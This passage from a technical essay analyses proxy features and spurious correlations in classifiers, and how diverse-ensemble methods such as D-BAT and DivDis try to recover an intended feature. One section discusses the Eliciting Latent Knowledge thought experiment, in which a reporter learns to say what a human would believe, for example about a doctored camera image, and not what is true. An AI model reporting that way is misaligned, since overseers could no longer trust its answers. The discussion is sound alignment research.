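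The same calculation shows that neutralizing a proxy can make some cases worse. Suppose the intended feature is right 90% of the time (a vote of 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and the object 85% (1.73). On an image where only the background is wrong, the intended feature and the object together outvote it by 3.93 to 2.94, and the classifier gets the image right. If the designers neutralize the object, they remove a proxy that happened to support the correct answer, and the classifier gets the image wrong because the background outvotes the intended feature by 2.94 to 2.20. Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst combination of proxies never falls as the designers neutralize more of them, though accuracy in other combinations can.

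In this model, a head does not have to ignore every proxy, as long as the intended feature outweighs the ones that remain. If one or two proxies carry most of the votes, the intended feature may outweigh the rest once those are gone, even if many weak proxies remain. The proofs cover only linear classifiers and independent features, although Alavi reports the same signs in deep networks trained on images.

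Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed proxies more broadly in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious correlation, such as answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella. The model proposed 1,717 cases, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

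For each accepted case, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the suspected proxy and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the proxy was present. This left 124 distinct correlations. The most eye-catching object in the scene misled the model in about 37% of them, and an object that usually appears with the wrong answer misled it in 33%.

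Each of the benchmark's 124 correlations belongs to its own question, so there is roughly one proxy per label, and 124 is not the number of proxies that come before any one intended feature. The procedure also starts from errors, so it misses every proxy that happened to give the right answer. On the other hand, human reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of the proposed cases, so it is easy to overestimate how many errors are due to proxies. The benchmark does show that many kinds of proxies affect models trained on very large and varied data.

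A count of proxies can only include those that someone thought to test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that evaluations usually check whether a model avoids specific known proxies, and that removing those can push the model towards unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce reliance on several proxies at once, acknowledges that images and text may well contain others and that their effects on one another are unknown.

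### Predicting what a human would believe

The best-known case in AI alignment of a proxy that might be simpler than the intended feature is a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It involves an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would lead to a theft and a doctored camera image. To predict that image, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, but a person who sees only the video would think the diamond was safe.

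The proposed remedy is to add a second head, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on situations they fully understand and hope that it will also answer truthfully in the others. The intended reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. The proxy is a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give identical answers in training, and so have the same training error, unless the people make mistakes. In that case the simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

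Christiano and colleagues argue that whether a penalty on complexity favors the translator over the simulator depends on the size of the predictor. The translator looks simpler at first because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the simulator stays as complex as human reasoning however large the predictor becomes, while the translator can grow more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor works with solid objects, finding the diamond in its computation is easy. If it works with molecules, the translation is longer, and it is longer still for atoms or fields.

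If the simulator took 10,000 bits and the translator took 1,500 bits for each level between the predictor's concepts and human ones, the translator would be shorter up to six levels (9,000 bits) and longer from the seventh (10,500 bits). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones or whether the translator's length grows anything like this.

The thought experiment also contains more than one proxy. To rule out the simulator, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would now make mistakes. But a reporter that applies human concepts as well as anyone could, checking for every trick a person might have thought of, would still fit the data. If AI assistants then teach people new concepts, and those people devise and label subtler tricks, a reporter that imitates these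 better-informed people would fit the new data. Each improvement to the training data removes one proxy but leaves a more elaborate one, so the direct translator could have a rank well above 2.

Christiano and colleagues raise several objections in the report itself. They reject a training strategy as soon as anyone can describe a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so their argument shows that the simulator could be simpler but not how often it would be. They call their example about levels of physics unrealistic, and note that it can't go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They find it plausible at first glance that direct translation is the most natural way for a network to answer. A penalty on computing time may also favour the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed. By the end, they no longer think there is clearly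 a fundamental difficulty. They also describe a common optimistic view that the problem will be easy in practice, and that training on questions with known answers will generalize to honest answers on harder ones.

A later paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. The researchers fitted linear probes, which are about the simplest heads possible, to the models' internal activations. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, particularly in the middle layers, so translation was simple for these models. But people could check the answers to these questions, whereas Christiano and colleagues' argument is about models with concepts that people lack.

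*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tested methods for drawing out a language model's knowledge with no labels or with labels only for easy cases. On a collection of political claims, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but with every method except one, the answers agreed more closely with the claims' political leaning than with their truth. In a second data set, the researchers asked about sexual explicitness, and the answers mostly followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Political leaning and toxicity are not human simulators, but the researchers think they influenced the answers because they are more salient to the model than the requested features.

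### Reasons to expect a low rank

Neural networks often work well on inputs that differ from their training data, which would be surprising if simple features were nearly always wrong. Teney and colleagues mention simplicity bias as a proposed reason. On this view, the regularities people care about tend to be simple, so a learner that tries simple rules first will often find the intended rule early. They add that researchers still poorly understand why networks' biases suit real data so well. Only success on data from new sources supports the simplicity explanation, since a proxy also does well on held-out data from the training source.

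A preference for simplicity also excludes rules more complex than the intended one, as it did for a while in the coloured-digit experiment of Marty and colleagues. The ranking contains these complex rules too, and by the count above there are far more long descriptions than short ones. A learner without the bias would have no reason to choose the intended feature over any of these rules.

A second reason is that many proxies have exceptions, as the chest drain did, and with enough data a proxy together with its exceptions becomes more complex than the intended feature. Only proxies with few or no exceptions remain simpler, and data from many sources may not contain many of them. For example, borders and compression match the label perfectly when the data comes from two websites, but much less well when it comes from two hundred.

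Several imperfect proxies, however, can be more accurate together than any one alone. If proxies are right 95% of the time and err independently, the majority of three is right 99.3% of the time, the majority of five 99.88%, and the majority of nine 99.997%. When one proxy is wrong about an image, the majority is usually still right. So the argument from exceptions is strong when proxies are few or tend to fail on the same images, and weak when they are many and independent. UrbanCars has only two proxies, and even there both were wrong in just 0.25% of the training images.

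The third reason is pretraining. A feature's length in bits depends on what the learner already knows. The definition used by Marty and colleagues allows a learning algorithm to have any amount of prior knowledge, which shortens some descriptions. A network with random weights needs a long rule to describe the shape of a cow, while one that has already learned to recognize animals may need little more than a pointer to an existing feature. Pretraining could therefore move the intended feature from far down the ranking to near the top without any change to the task.

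Pretraining also shortens the descriptions of proxies, and measurements of whether it reduces reliance on them are mixed. In the watermark test, a version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, recognized cartons 12 points better when the watermark was present. A network of similar size trained only on ImageNet improved by 34 points. Pretraining therefore reduced reliance on the watermark but did not eliminate it, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the collections used to train such models. When researchers swapped the backgrounds of images, one pretrained network lost 10.4 points, while its counterpart trained only on ImageNet lost 5.4.

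Language models pretrained on text show a similar pattern. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an algorithm that labels data using only what a pretrained language model already represents. Such models are far better than people at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, so this concept must be simple for them. But when the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better, the algorithm did no better than chance.

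The researchers designed this task to be impossible, since the model had no information about the preference. It still shows that a rule can be very short in English, as "mentions the sun" is, without being near the top of a model's ranking for "better poem". Pretraining may help designers a great deal when their intended feature matches a common human concept, but it may not help at all when their requirement is unusual.

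### Why nobody can read the rank off the training data

Teney and colleagues designed a collage task in which each image combines four small pictures. The intended feature has rank 1 if the designers mean the digit, which is the easiest of the four for networks to learn, and rank 4 if they mean the photograph, which is the hardest. The images and labels are the same in both cases, so analyzing them cannot reveal which feature is intended.

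The same is true of ordinary photographs. Teney and colleagues also used a data set of people doing things in typical places, such as climbing on rock, where the test photos show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. They point out that the training photos would work equally well for teaching a model to recognize places. Alavi makes the general point that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. When the features are completely correlated, the labels don't show which one the designers intend the model to use.

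Finding the intended feature's rank requires knowing that feature, which other features fit the labels, and the order in which a given network learns them all. The measured rankings all come from data in which researchers planted the features, such as the slabs, the collages and UrbanCars.

One can still get a partial answer by training a network, finding out which feature it uses, making that feature useless and training again. If the intended feature appears on the fifth round, its rank is about 5 for that network. If it has not appeared after ten rounds, its rank is probably above 10. Each round requires inputs on which the features disagree and a person who can recognize the intended feature.

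## Adding diverse models one at a time

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposes Diversity-By-disAgreement Training (D-BAT), which automates the search for one feature after another, so nobody has to identify the features along the way. D-BAT trains each new model to fit the labels while disagreeing with the earlier models on unlabeled data.

### From the first model to the second

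The first model gets ordinary training on the labeled data, so with cows and camels it would probably learn the background. D-BAT then freezes this model and starts a second, separate network. Each training step uses one batch of labeled examples and one of unlabeled inputs. The labeled examples contribute the usual classification loss, and each unlabeled input contributes a penalty for agreeing with the first model. With two classes, the penalty is

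A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Training the second network minimizes

label loss + α × A,

where α sets the weight of disagreement. Suppose the first model is 99% sure that an animal on sand is a camel. If the second is 99% sure that it is a cow, the penalty is 0.02. If the second is undecided, the penalty is 0.69, and if it is also 99% sure of a camel, 3.92.

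Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst-case argument. Without labels, nobody can measure the first model's error on new data. But if at least one rule is right on both the training data and the new data, that error can't exceed the most the first model could disagree, on the new data, with any rule that fits the training labels. The second model is an attempt to find the rule that disagrees most, which need not rely on the next simplest feature.

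D-BAT's loss uses a logarithm because gradient descent can't directly optimize a plain count of disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that nobody has proved that minimizing this loss also maximizes the count, even with ideal data and a fully flexible model. They prove that two similar losses from other methods lack this property, but their proofs don't cover D-BAT's.

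The same loss could train both models at once. Pagliardini and colleagues had some success with joint training but found it unstable. In a two-dimensional example, training in sequence produced the simplest boundary and then a different simple one. Joint training missed the simplest boundary and produced two that were more complex. They advise against joint training because the simplest rule may be the right one.

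### Results with two models

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with two models on six image datasets. Each cell below shows the test accuracy of an ordinary model, followed by that of the better D-BAT model.

| Data set | Unlabeled data from the test conditions | Unlabeled data from other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
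| Digit joined to car or truck | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% → 88.7% | not reported |
| Office-Home (household and office items) | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 (cancer detection) | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

In the first three datasets, a simple proxy matches every training label. The ordinary models performed close to chance, while the second D-BAT model learned a good deal about the shape, the clothing or the vehicle. In the version of Waterbirds used here, the correlation between bird and background is 95%, so an ordinary model can still improve its fit to the training data by learning about birds.

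The researchers chose between the two models by their accuracy on labeled validation data. For the first three collections, the proxy was random in those data, so this choice already used the kind of labels needed for disambiguation.

The best α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001, which was the value for Camelyon17. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for such small values. First, a large network can easily find an uninteresting way to disagree on the unlabeled data. Second, if the unlabeled data resemble the training data, the first model is probably right about many of them, so strong pressure to disagree forces the second model into errors.

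### One new feature per model

In the ideal case, each new model takes up the simplest feature that no earlier model uses. Model 1 then uses the feature of rank 1, model 2 the feature of rank 2, and so on. The ensemble covers an intended feature of rank r only if

K ≥ r.

In the collage of four pictures, one model is enough if the designers intend the digit, but they need four if they intend the photograph. If the intended feature has 49 simpler proxies, they need 50 models. These must be trained one after another, because training each one requires the final predictions of all the earlier ones.

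Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe D-BAT's aim as finding a rule that "may be somewhere within the top-k simplest hypotheses". They do not prove that D-BAT goes through those rules in order of simplicity.

Another sequential method gives some evidence that successive networks learn features in order from simple to complex. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on MNIST-CIFAR images in repeated rounds of projected gradient descent, a form of training that restricts how the weights can move. The middle layers of networks from late rounds held substantially more information about the CIFAR photograph than those from early rounds. But in a separate image-classification test, ensembles built this way did not seem to improve on ensembles that differed only in their random seeds.

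### Why a third cue breaks the sequence

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT's second model learns the feature the first model left unused when there are exactly two features. In their theorem, colour and shape both match every training label, and the first model uses colour. The unlabeled data contain only the two combinations in which colour and shape conflict. To disagree with the first model on both, the second model has to use shape.

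The result does not carry over to three cues. Suppose cues a, b and c all match the training labels, and the first model uses a. The unlabeled data contain the six mixed combinations:

| a | b | c | Does b contradict a? | Rule that contradicts a most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |

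Cues b and c each contradict a on four of the six combinations. The reversal rule in the last column, which is not one of the three cues, contradicts a on all six. It gives the opposite of a except when all three cues agree, so it also fits every training label. If both models are 99% sure of every answer, the reversal rule's average penalty is 0.02, while cue b's is 1.32. The reversal rule therefore has a lower total loss than cue b for any positive α.

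The gap widens with more cues. With four cues, b contradicts a on 8 of the 14 mixed combinations, and with ten cues it does so on just over half. The reversal rule still contradicts a on every mixed combination.

Only the network's simplicity bias favours b over the reversal rule, and the strength of that bias depends on which cues the network has already learned. The reversal rule is equivalent to a majority vote among b, c and the opposite of a. A network trained from scratch must learn both b and c to compute this vote, so b alone is easier to learn. But if a pretrained backbone already represents all three cues, one linear boundary is enough for the vote, just as it is for b. The two rules are then equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, which counts linear pieces.

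The reversal rule is an example of a failure that Pagliardini and colleagues describe. If distinguishing unlabeled inputs from training inputs is easier than learning a new feature, the second model can reverse the first model's answer on the unlabeled inputs without learning one. This may partly explain why accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images was only 58.0% with the other unlabeled data. The images in that data had frogs, cats and other things in place of cars and trucks, so a network could easily distinguish them from the training set.

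There is evidence that the network's preferences influence what D-BAT finds. Benoit and colleagues trained two fresh networks on labels predicted by D-BAT models and measured how often the two agreed on unseen photographs. The networks agreed on 82% of the images, compared with 83% when trained on the intended labels and 63% when the labels outside the original training set were random. The D-BAT models had therefore found rules that networks learn consistently, but their accuracy on the intended two-class task was only 60.1%.

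Pretraining affected which of these easily learned rules the second model found. When Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT on Waterbirds, a second model trained from scratch had 25.3% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, while a pretrained one had 59.1%. Even so, agreement between fresh networks was high in both cases.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) describes a larger ensemble of ten models trained to disagree on images with several cues. Again, only some of the models abandoned the main proxy and relied more on another cue. Extra unlabeled images of coloured shapes raised the share of models that avoided colour by only about 1% to 7%. More disagreement was also associated with lower average accuracy.

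### The third model

For larger ensembles, Pagliardini and colleagues penalize each new model for agreeing with each earlier model, then multiply the sum of these penalties by a scaling factor. As printed, the factor divides by zero for the second model, apparently because of a numbering error. Any positive factor would leave the sum's minimum in the same place. With more than two classes, the penalty groups all classes other than the new model's top prediction into one. With two classes, this gives the same formula as before.

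Pagliardini and colleagues do not work out what the penalties imply for a third model, so the derivation that follows is not theirs. Suppose that, for some unlabeled input, model 1 is certain of class 1 and model 2 is certain of class 0. Let p be the probability that model 3 gives to class 1. Its penalty for agreeing with model 1 is −log(1 − p), and its penalty for agreeing with model 2 is −log p. Together they come to

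−log(1 − p) − log p = −log( p(1 − p) ).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so the penalty is lowest there, at 1.39. It rises to 2.41 at p = 0.9 and 4.62 at p = 0.99, and has the same values at p = 0.1 and p = 0.01. Wherever the first two models confidently disagree, the loss therefore pushes the third model's prediction towards 1/2, whichever feature it might otherwise have used.

In the three-cue example, suppose the second model did learn b. Models 1 and 2 then disagree on four of the six mixed combinations, where the loss favours an undecided prediction from the third model. On the other two, a and b agree and c differs from both, so some of the training signal still pushes the third model towards c.

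If the second model learned the reversal rule, it contradicts the first on all six combinations. The unlabeled data then provide no training signal that favors c over anything else for the third model.

The problem gets worse as the ensemble grows. When the earlier models are all certain, the new model minimises its penalty by giving class 1 a probability equal to the share of earlier models that chose class 0. The loss therefore favours a firm answer only where the earlier models all agree. If nine models use nine independent cues, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, they all agree on one input in 256.

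A third model may still learn the intended feature. A model that gives 51% to the correct class still gets the answer right, and the network's simplicity bias could be enough to produce that small margin. The disagreement term also has less effect if α is small or if the earlier models are themselves unsure. But with two classes, D-BAT's loss does not generally push the third model to learn the third feature.

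With more classes, more models can confidently disagree with one another. If model 1 is certain of a cow and model 2 of a camel, a third model can avoid both penalties by confidently answering "horse". Once the earlier models have used every class once, the penalty is lowest when the new model gives its top class a probability of (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. This is 67% for three classes and 90% for ten, so the push towards indecision weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. However, a model can answer "horse" without having learned anything new about cows.

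### How the unlabeled data change the second model

The second model also depends on the spurious ratio, which is how often the proxy and the intended feature agree in the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues compared D-BAT with DivDis-Seq, their version of DivDis that trains one model after another. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on every unlabeled input. DivDis uses a mutual-information loss, which is lowest when the two models' predictions are statistically independent. With two equally common classes, independent models disagree on half of the inputs.

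Their Proposition 1 shows this for points in a square. The training examples of class 0 fill the top-left quarter, and those of class 1 fill the bottom-right. The intended rule separates left from right, and the proxy separates top from bottom. Both fit all the training labels but give opposite labels in the other two quarters. The models can only draw a straight boundary through the centre, and the first model has learned the proxy.

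| Unlabeled data | Spurious ratio | D-BAT's second model | DivDis-Seq's second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two quarters where the rules conflict | 0 | the intended rule | a diagonal boundary |
| All four quarters equally | 0.5 | the exact opposite of the proxy | the intended rule |

At a ratio of 0, the intended rule contradicts the proxy on every unlabeled point, so D-BAT finds it. DivDis-Seq's second model has a diagonal boundary, halfway between the proxy's horizontal line and the intended rule's vertical one. This boundary cuts both conflicting quarters in half, so the second model agrees with the first on exactly half of the unlabeled points. At a ratio of 0.5, the intended rule agrees with the proxy on half of the points, so DivDis-Seq finds it. D-BAT still favours contradicting the proxy on every point. Only the opposite of the proxy does that, but it gets every training example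 wrong.

In the last case, the proof assumes that the models' predictions are completely certain, which makes the penalty for a single agreement infinite. The argument is somewhat loose because the usual label loss is also infinite for a prediction that is certain but wrong. But Benoit and colleagues also trained linear classifiers with ordinary, uncertain predictions and saw the same pattern. When they used a small neural network, D-BAT's second model misclassified training points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

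The pattern appeared in images too. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis-Seq at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best ratio. Choosing the best α for each ratio did not remove the problem. The effect was smaller on face photographs where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the proxy. When the ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while DivDis-Seq's rose from 84.8% to 86.1%. With complete correlation, D-BAT reached only 74.6% and DivDis-Seq only 73.2%.

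D-BAT can still work at a ratio of 0.5. In the digit-and-vehicle test of Pagliardini and colleagues, the digits in the test images were random, so unlabeled images from the same source should have had a ratio of about 0.5, yet the better D-BAT model reached 73.3%. One possible explanation is the weight on disagreement, α. Benoit and colleagues set it to 5 for D-BAT in their main image experiments, while Pagliardini and colleagues used at most 1, and a lower weight gives the training labels more influence.

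With many proxies, a ratio near 0.5 is hard to avoid. If all the cues vary independently, each proxy agrees with the intended feature on half of the inputs. With two classes, proxies that all have a ratio of 0 are each the exact opposite of the intended feature on the unlabeled data, so they agree with one another there. A second model that disagrees with one of them then disagrees with all of them, so D-BAT can reach the intended feature with K = 2, whatever that feature's rank.

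Another experiment by Benoit and colleagues suggests that the second model can skip a proxy even under weaker conditions. They split ten kinds of photographs into two classes and chose two proxies, one suited to a fully connected network and the other to a ResNet-18. Both proxies matched every training label, and networks learn both more consistently than the intended feature, which therefore probably had a rank of about 3.

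In one unlabeled set, the intended feature was always the opposite of the fully connected network's proxy and unrelated to the ResNet's. D-BAT with two fully connected networks reached 89.2% on this set, apparently skipping the ResNet's proxy, while two ResNets reached only 56.7%. When the researchers swapped the proxies' roles, the fully connected networks fell to 55.4% and the ResNets rose to 77.0%. Collecting unlabeled data that let the second model skip proxies therefore requires knowing which proxy the first model will learn.

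## Training many diverse heads at once

When D-BAT's first two models are already fixed and disagree with each other, the loss gives the third little guidance. If all the heads train together, training can still move any of them to a different feature. DivDis trains the heads together and makes their predictions on unlabeled data statistically independent. The method of Teney and colleagues needs no unlabeled data and instead makes the heads respond to different changes in the training inputs.

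### Independent predictions on unlabeled data

Each training step of DivDis uses a batch of labeled examples and a batch of unlabeled inputs, and adjusts the heads and their shared backbone together to minimize

Σ L(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ R(i).

L(i) is head i's ordinary classification loss on the labeled examples. I(i, j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabeled inputs, and its sum covers all pairs of heads. R(i) is a penalty that controls how often head i predicts each class. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

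Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

I(i, j) = Σ p(y, z) · ln( p(y, z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ).

Here p(y, z) is the share of unlabeled inputs for which head i answers y and head j answers z, while p(y) and p(z) are the shares for each head separately. The sum covers all combinations of answers. This table shows several ways in which two heads might classify 100 unlabeled photos, with head 1's answer given first:

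| | Cow, cow | Cow, camel | Camel, cow | Camel, camel | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Mostly agree | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Always disagree | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Head 1 always answers "cow" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, each head labels half of the photos "cow", so independent heads would both output "cow" on 25 photos instead of 40. The two cells where the heads agree contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.188 each. The two cells where they disagree contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.25) = −0.092 each, so the total is 0.19.

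The DivDis loss penalizes two heads that always disagree as much as two that always agree. Lee and colleagues wanted this property because a head that reverses every answer of another head still uses the same features. In the three-cue example, D-BAT's loss was lower for the reversal rule than for cue b. If the unlabeled data contain all eight combinations of the cues equally often, the reversal rule's mutual information with cue a is 0.13 and that of cue b is 0, so the DivDis loss is lower for b.

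The second row also applies to a correct pair of heads when the unlabeled data is imperfect. If 80% of the unlabeled animals stand on their usual background, a perfect shape head and a perfect background head agree on 80% of the photos and have a penalty of 0.19. The heads could lower this penalty only by getting some photos wrong.

The last row shows why DivDis needs the class-share penalty. A head that answers "cow" on every unlabeled photo reveals nothing about the other head, so its mutual information is 0 although it has learned nothing useful. The penalty is

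R(i) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where q(y) is the share of class y that the designers expect, for instance its share of the training labels. With equal expected shares, a head that always answers "cow" has a penalty of 0.69, while one that answers "cow" 60% of the time has a penalty of only 0.02. Lee and colleagues treat this term as optional. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.5% on fully correlated Waterbirds, but rose from 85.6% to 85.9% on a set of face photos.

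A head can still satisfy DivDis's diversity and balance terms by giving 50% to each class on every unlabeled input. DivDis computes p(y, z) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each input and averaging over the batch, so such a head has zero mutual information with every other head, and its class shares are exactly balanced. Only the labeled data discourage this, since a head that is confident about the training animals will usually be confident about similar animals elsewhere.

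Lee and colleagues trained two heads on a two-dimensional test problem. For about the first 100 steps, both learned to fit the labels with similar boundaries, and their mutual information rose. It then fell as the boundaries moved apart. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to detecting pneumothorax, using unlabeled X-rays, half of which showed a chest drain. The chosen head had an AUC of 0.737 on cases without a drain, a modest gain over 0.717 for ordinary training, and it did about equally well on cases with one.

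### Different gradients at the training points

Teney and colleagues compare heads through their input gradients. A head's input gradient lists how much its score for the top class would change if each number in the input increased slightly. For two heads with scores g₁ and g₂, the penalty at a training point x₀ is the dot product

δ = ∇g₁(x₀) · ∇g₂(x₀),

which is large when both scores respond strongly to the same changes. Training minimizes the heads' label losses plus a weight λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of heads and all training points.

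The justification is a first-order approximation. Near a training point,

g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇g(x₀).

The label loss makes the first term about the same for every head, so any difference between the heads' predictions near x₀ must come from their gradients. If the gradients differ, the predictions move further apart as x moves away from x₀.

Suppose two numbers describe each photo, one for scenery and one for the animal's shape, and a positive score means "cow". A training photo of a cow on grass is the point (1, 1), and a photo of a cow on sand is (−1, 1). A scenery head has the gradient (1, 0) and a shape head has (0, 1), so the dot product of their gradients is 0. Both heads score the training photo at 1, but the scenery head scores the cow on sand at −1, while the shape head still scores it at 1. Two heads that weight both features equally, each with the gradient (0.5, 0.5), have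 a dot product of 0.5, and both score the cow on sand at 0.

The penalty can also fall below zero. Heads with gradients of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) still score the training photo at 1, but their dot product is −4, so their penalty is lower than that of the two clean heads. The second of these heads classifies the cow on sand correctly, but it relies on the opposite of scenery as well as on shape. Teney and colleagues tried versions of the penalty that use only the positive part or the absolute value of each gradient entry, so the product can't be negative. These versions performed about as well as the original, so the method doesn't seem to depend on opposing gradients.

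### What pairwise independence leaves open

With two cues, the DivDis loss has the right solution. Four rules fit all the training labels, and "a" and "b" are the only pair that is independent on balanced unlabeled data.

With three cues, this is no longer true. The parity of a, b and c is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise:

| a | b | c | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
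| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The training data contain only the first and last rows, where parity equals the label. In the four rows where a is 0, parity is 0 twice and 1 twice, and the same is true where a is 1. Knowing a therefore doesn't help predict parity, and by symmetry neither does knowing b or c. Parity is also 1 in half of the rows, so the class-share penalty is 0.

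The heads {a, b, parity} therefore have exactly the same loss as {a, b, c}. If the designers intend c, the first set is useless, because each of its heads matches c on only half of the balanced data.

A stricter measure of independence would not distinguish the two sets either. The outputs of a, b and parity take all eight combinations equally often, as do those of a, b and c, so the three heads in each set are independent as a group and not only in pairs.

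The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of cues, m. The parity of any odd number of cues fits the training labels, because it is 0 when all the cues are 0 and 1 when they are all 1. This gives 2ᵐ⁻¹ rules, and any two of them are independent on balanced data.

| Cues | Pairwise independent rules that fit the labels | Of these, single cues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 |
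| 10 | 512 | 10 |

If ten heads learned ten of the 512 rules at random, the chance that one of them was the intended cue would be about 2%. Tests with a single proxy cannot reveal this problem, because it arises only with three or more cues.

As with the reversal rule, only the learner's simplicity bias favours the single cue, because a network that computes parity must learn c and also combine it with a and b. Parity is not linearly separable, and Lampinen and colleagues found that their networks learned it late.

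Simplicity bias therefore makes ordinary training miss a complex feature, but it also gives a diverse ensemble a chance of finding one. Without it, nothing would lead a head to learn a single cue instead of one of the many parities.

This protection is weaker when the intended feature is very complex, because a parity of simple proxies does not involve that feature and may be easier to learn. Suppose the digit, the colour and the border of an image are simple proxies, and the intended feature is the shape of an animal. A fourth head could learn the parity of the three proxies and be independent of the other three heads. With five proxies, there are 11 parities of three or five of them, in addition to the five single cues. If the intended feature is the sixth simplest cue, its rank could then be anywhere from 6 to 17, depending on how hard parity is for the network to learn.

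Some evidence suggests that simplicity bias persists even when heads are trained to be diverse. Benoit and colleagues found that the heads from DivDis, like the models from D-BAT, implement rules that the same kind of network learns consistently. They note that the diversity term could have prevented this.

Lee and colleagues also trained two, three and five heads on a problem with three input numbers, and measured how strongly each head's predictions correlated with each number. Independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three, while the DivDis heads came much closer to using one number each. This is encouraging, but the measure would not identify a parity head, because parity is uncorrelated with each cue on its own.

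### How the heads divide the features

In a parallel method, the order of the heads is unrelated to the simplicity of the features they learn. The heads start from different random weights, and these weights determine which head learns which feature.

When Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks on the four-picture collages, the networks specialized. The network that did best on the handwritten digit had 95.4% accuracy on it and about 50% on the photograph. The network that did best on the house number had 79.3% accuracy on it and about 51% on both the handwritten digit and the photograph.

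More of the networks used the digit or the clothing than used the house number or the photograph, even when the collection was large. The gradient penalty may explain this. The digit occupied 64 pixels, and two networks that respond to different pixels of the same digit can have gradients with a dot product of 0. The penalty is then the same as for a pair in which one network uses the digit and the other uses the photograph.

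Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, which gave the digit 256 pixels. In their implementation of the gradient method, 8 or 16 networks then learned the digit and stayed at about chance on the other three cues. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to the number of input dimensions. DivDis, which compares predictions, still found other cues. Two heads that use different parts of a digit usually give the same answer, so the mutual information between their predictions is high.

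The same weakness may explain why Teney and colleagues abandoned sequential training, their original method. They had added parallel training only as a baseline. With sequential training, each new network used another pixel of the digit and never a different part of the image, even after a very large number of networks. Pagliardini and colleagues had the opposite experience with D-BAT and found joint training unstable, but D-BAT compares predictions instead of gradients.

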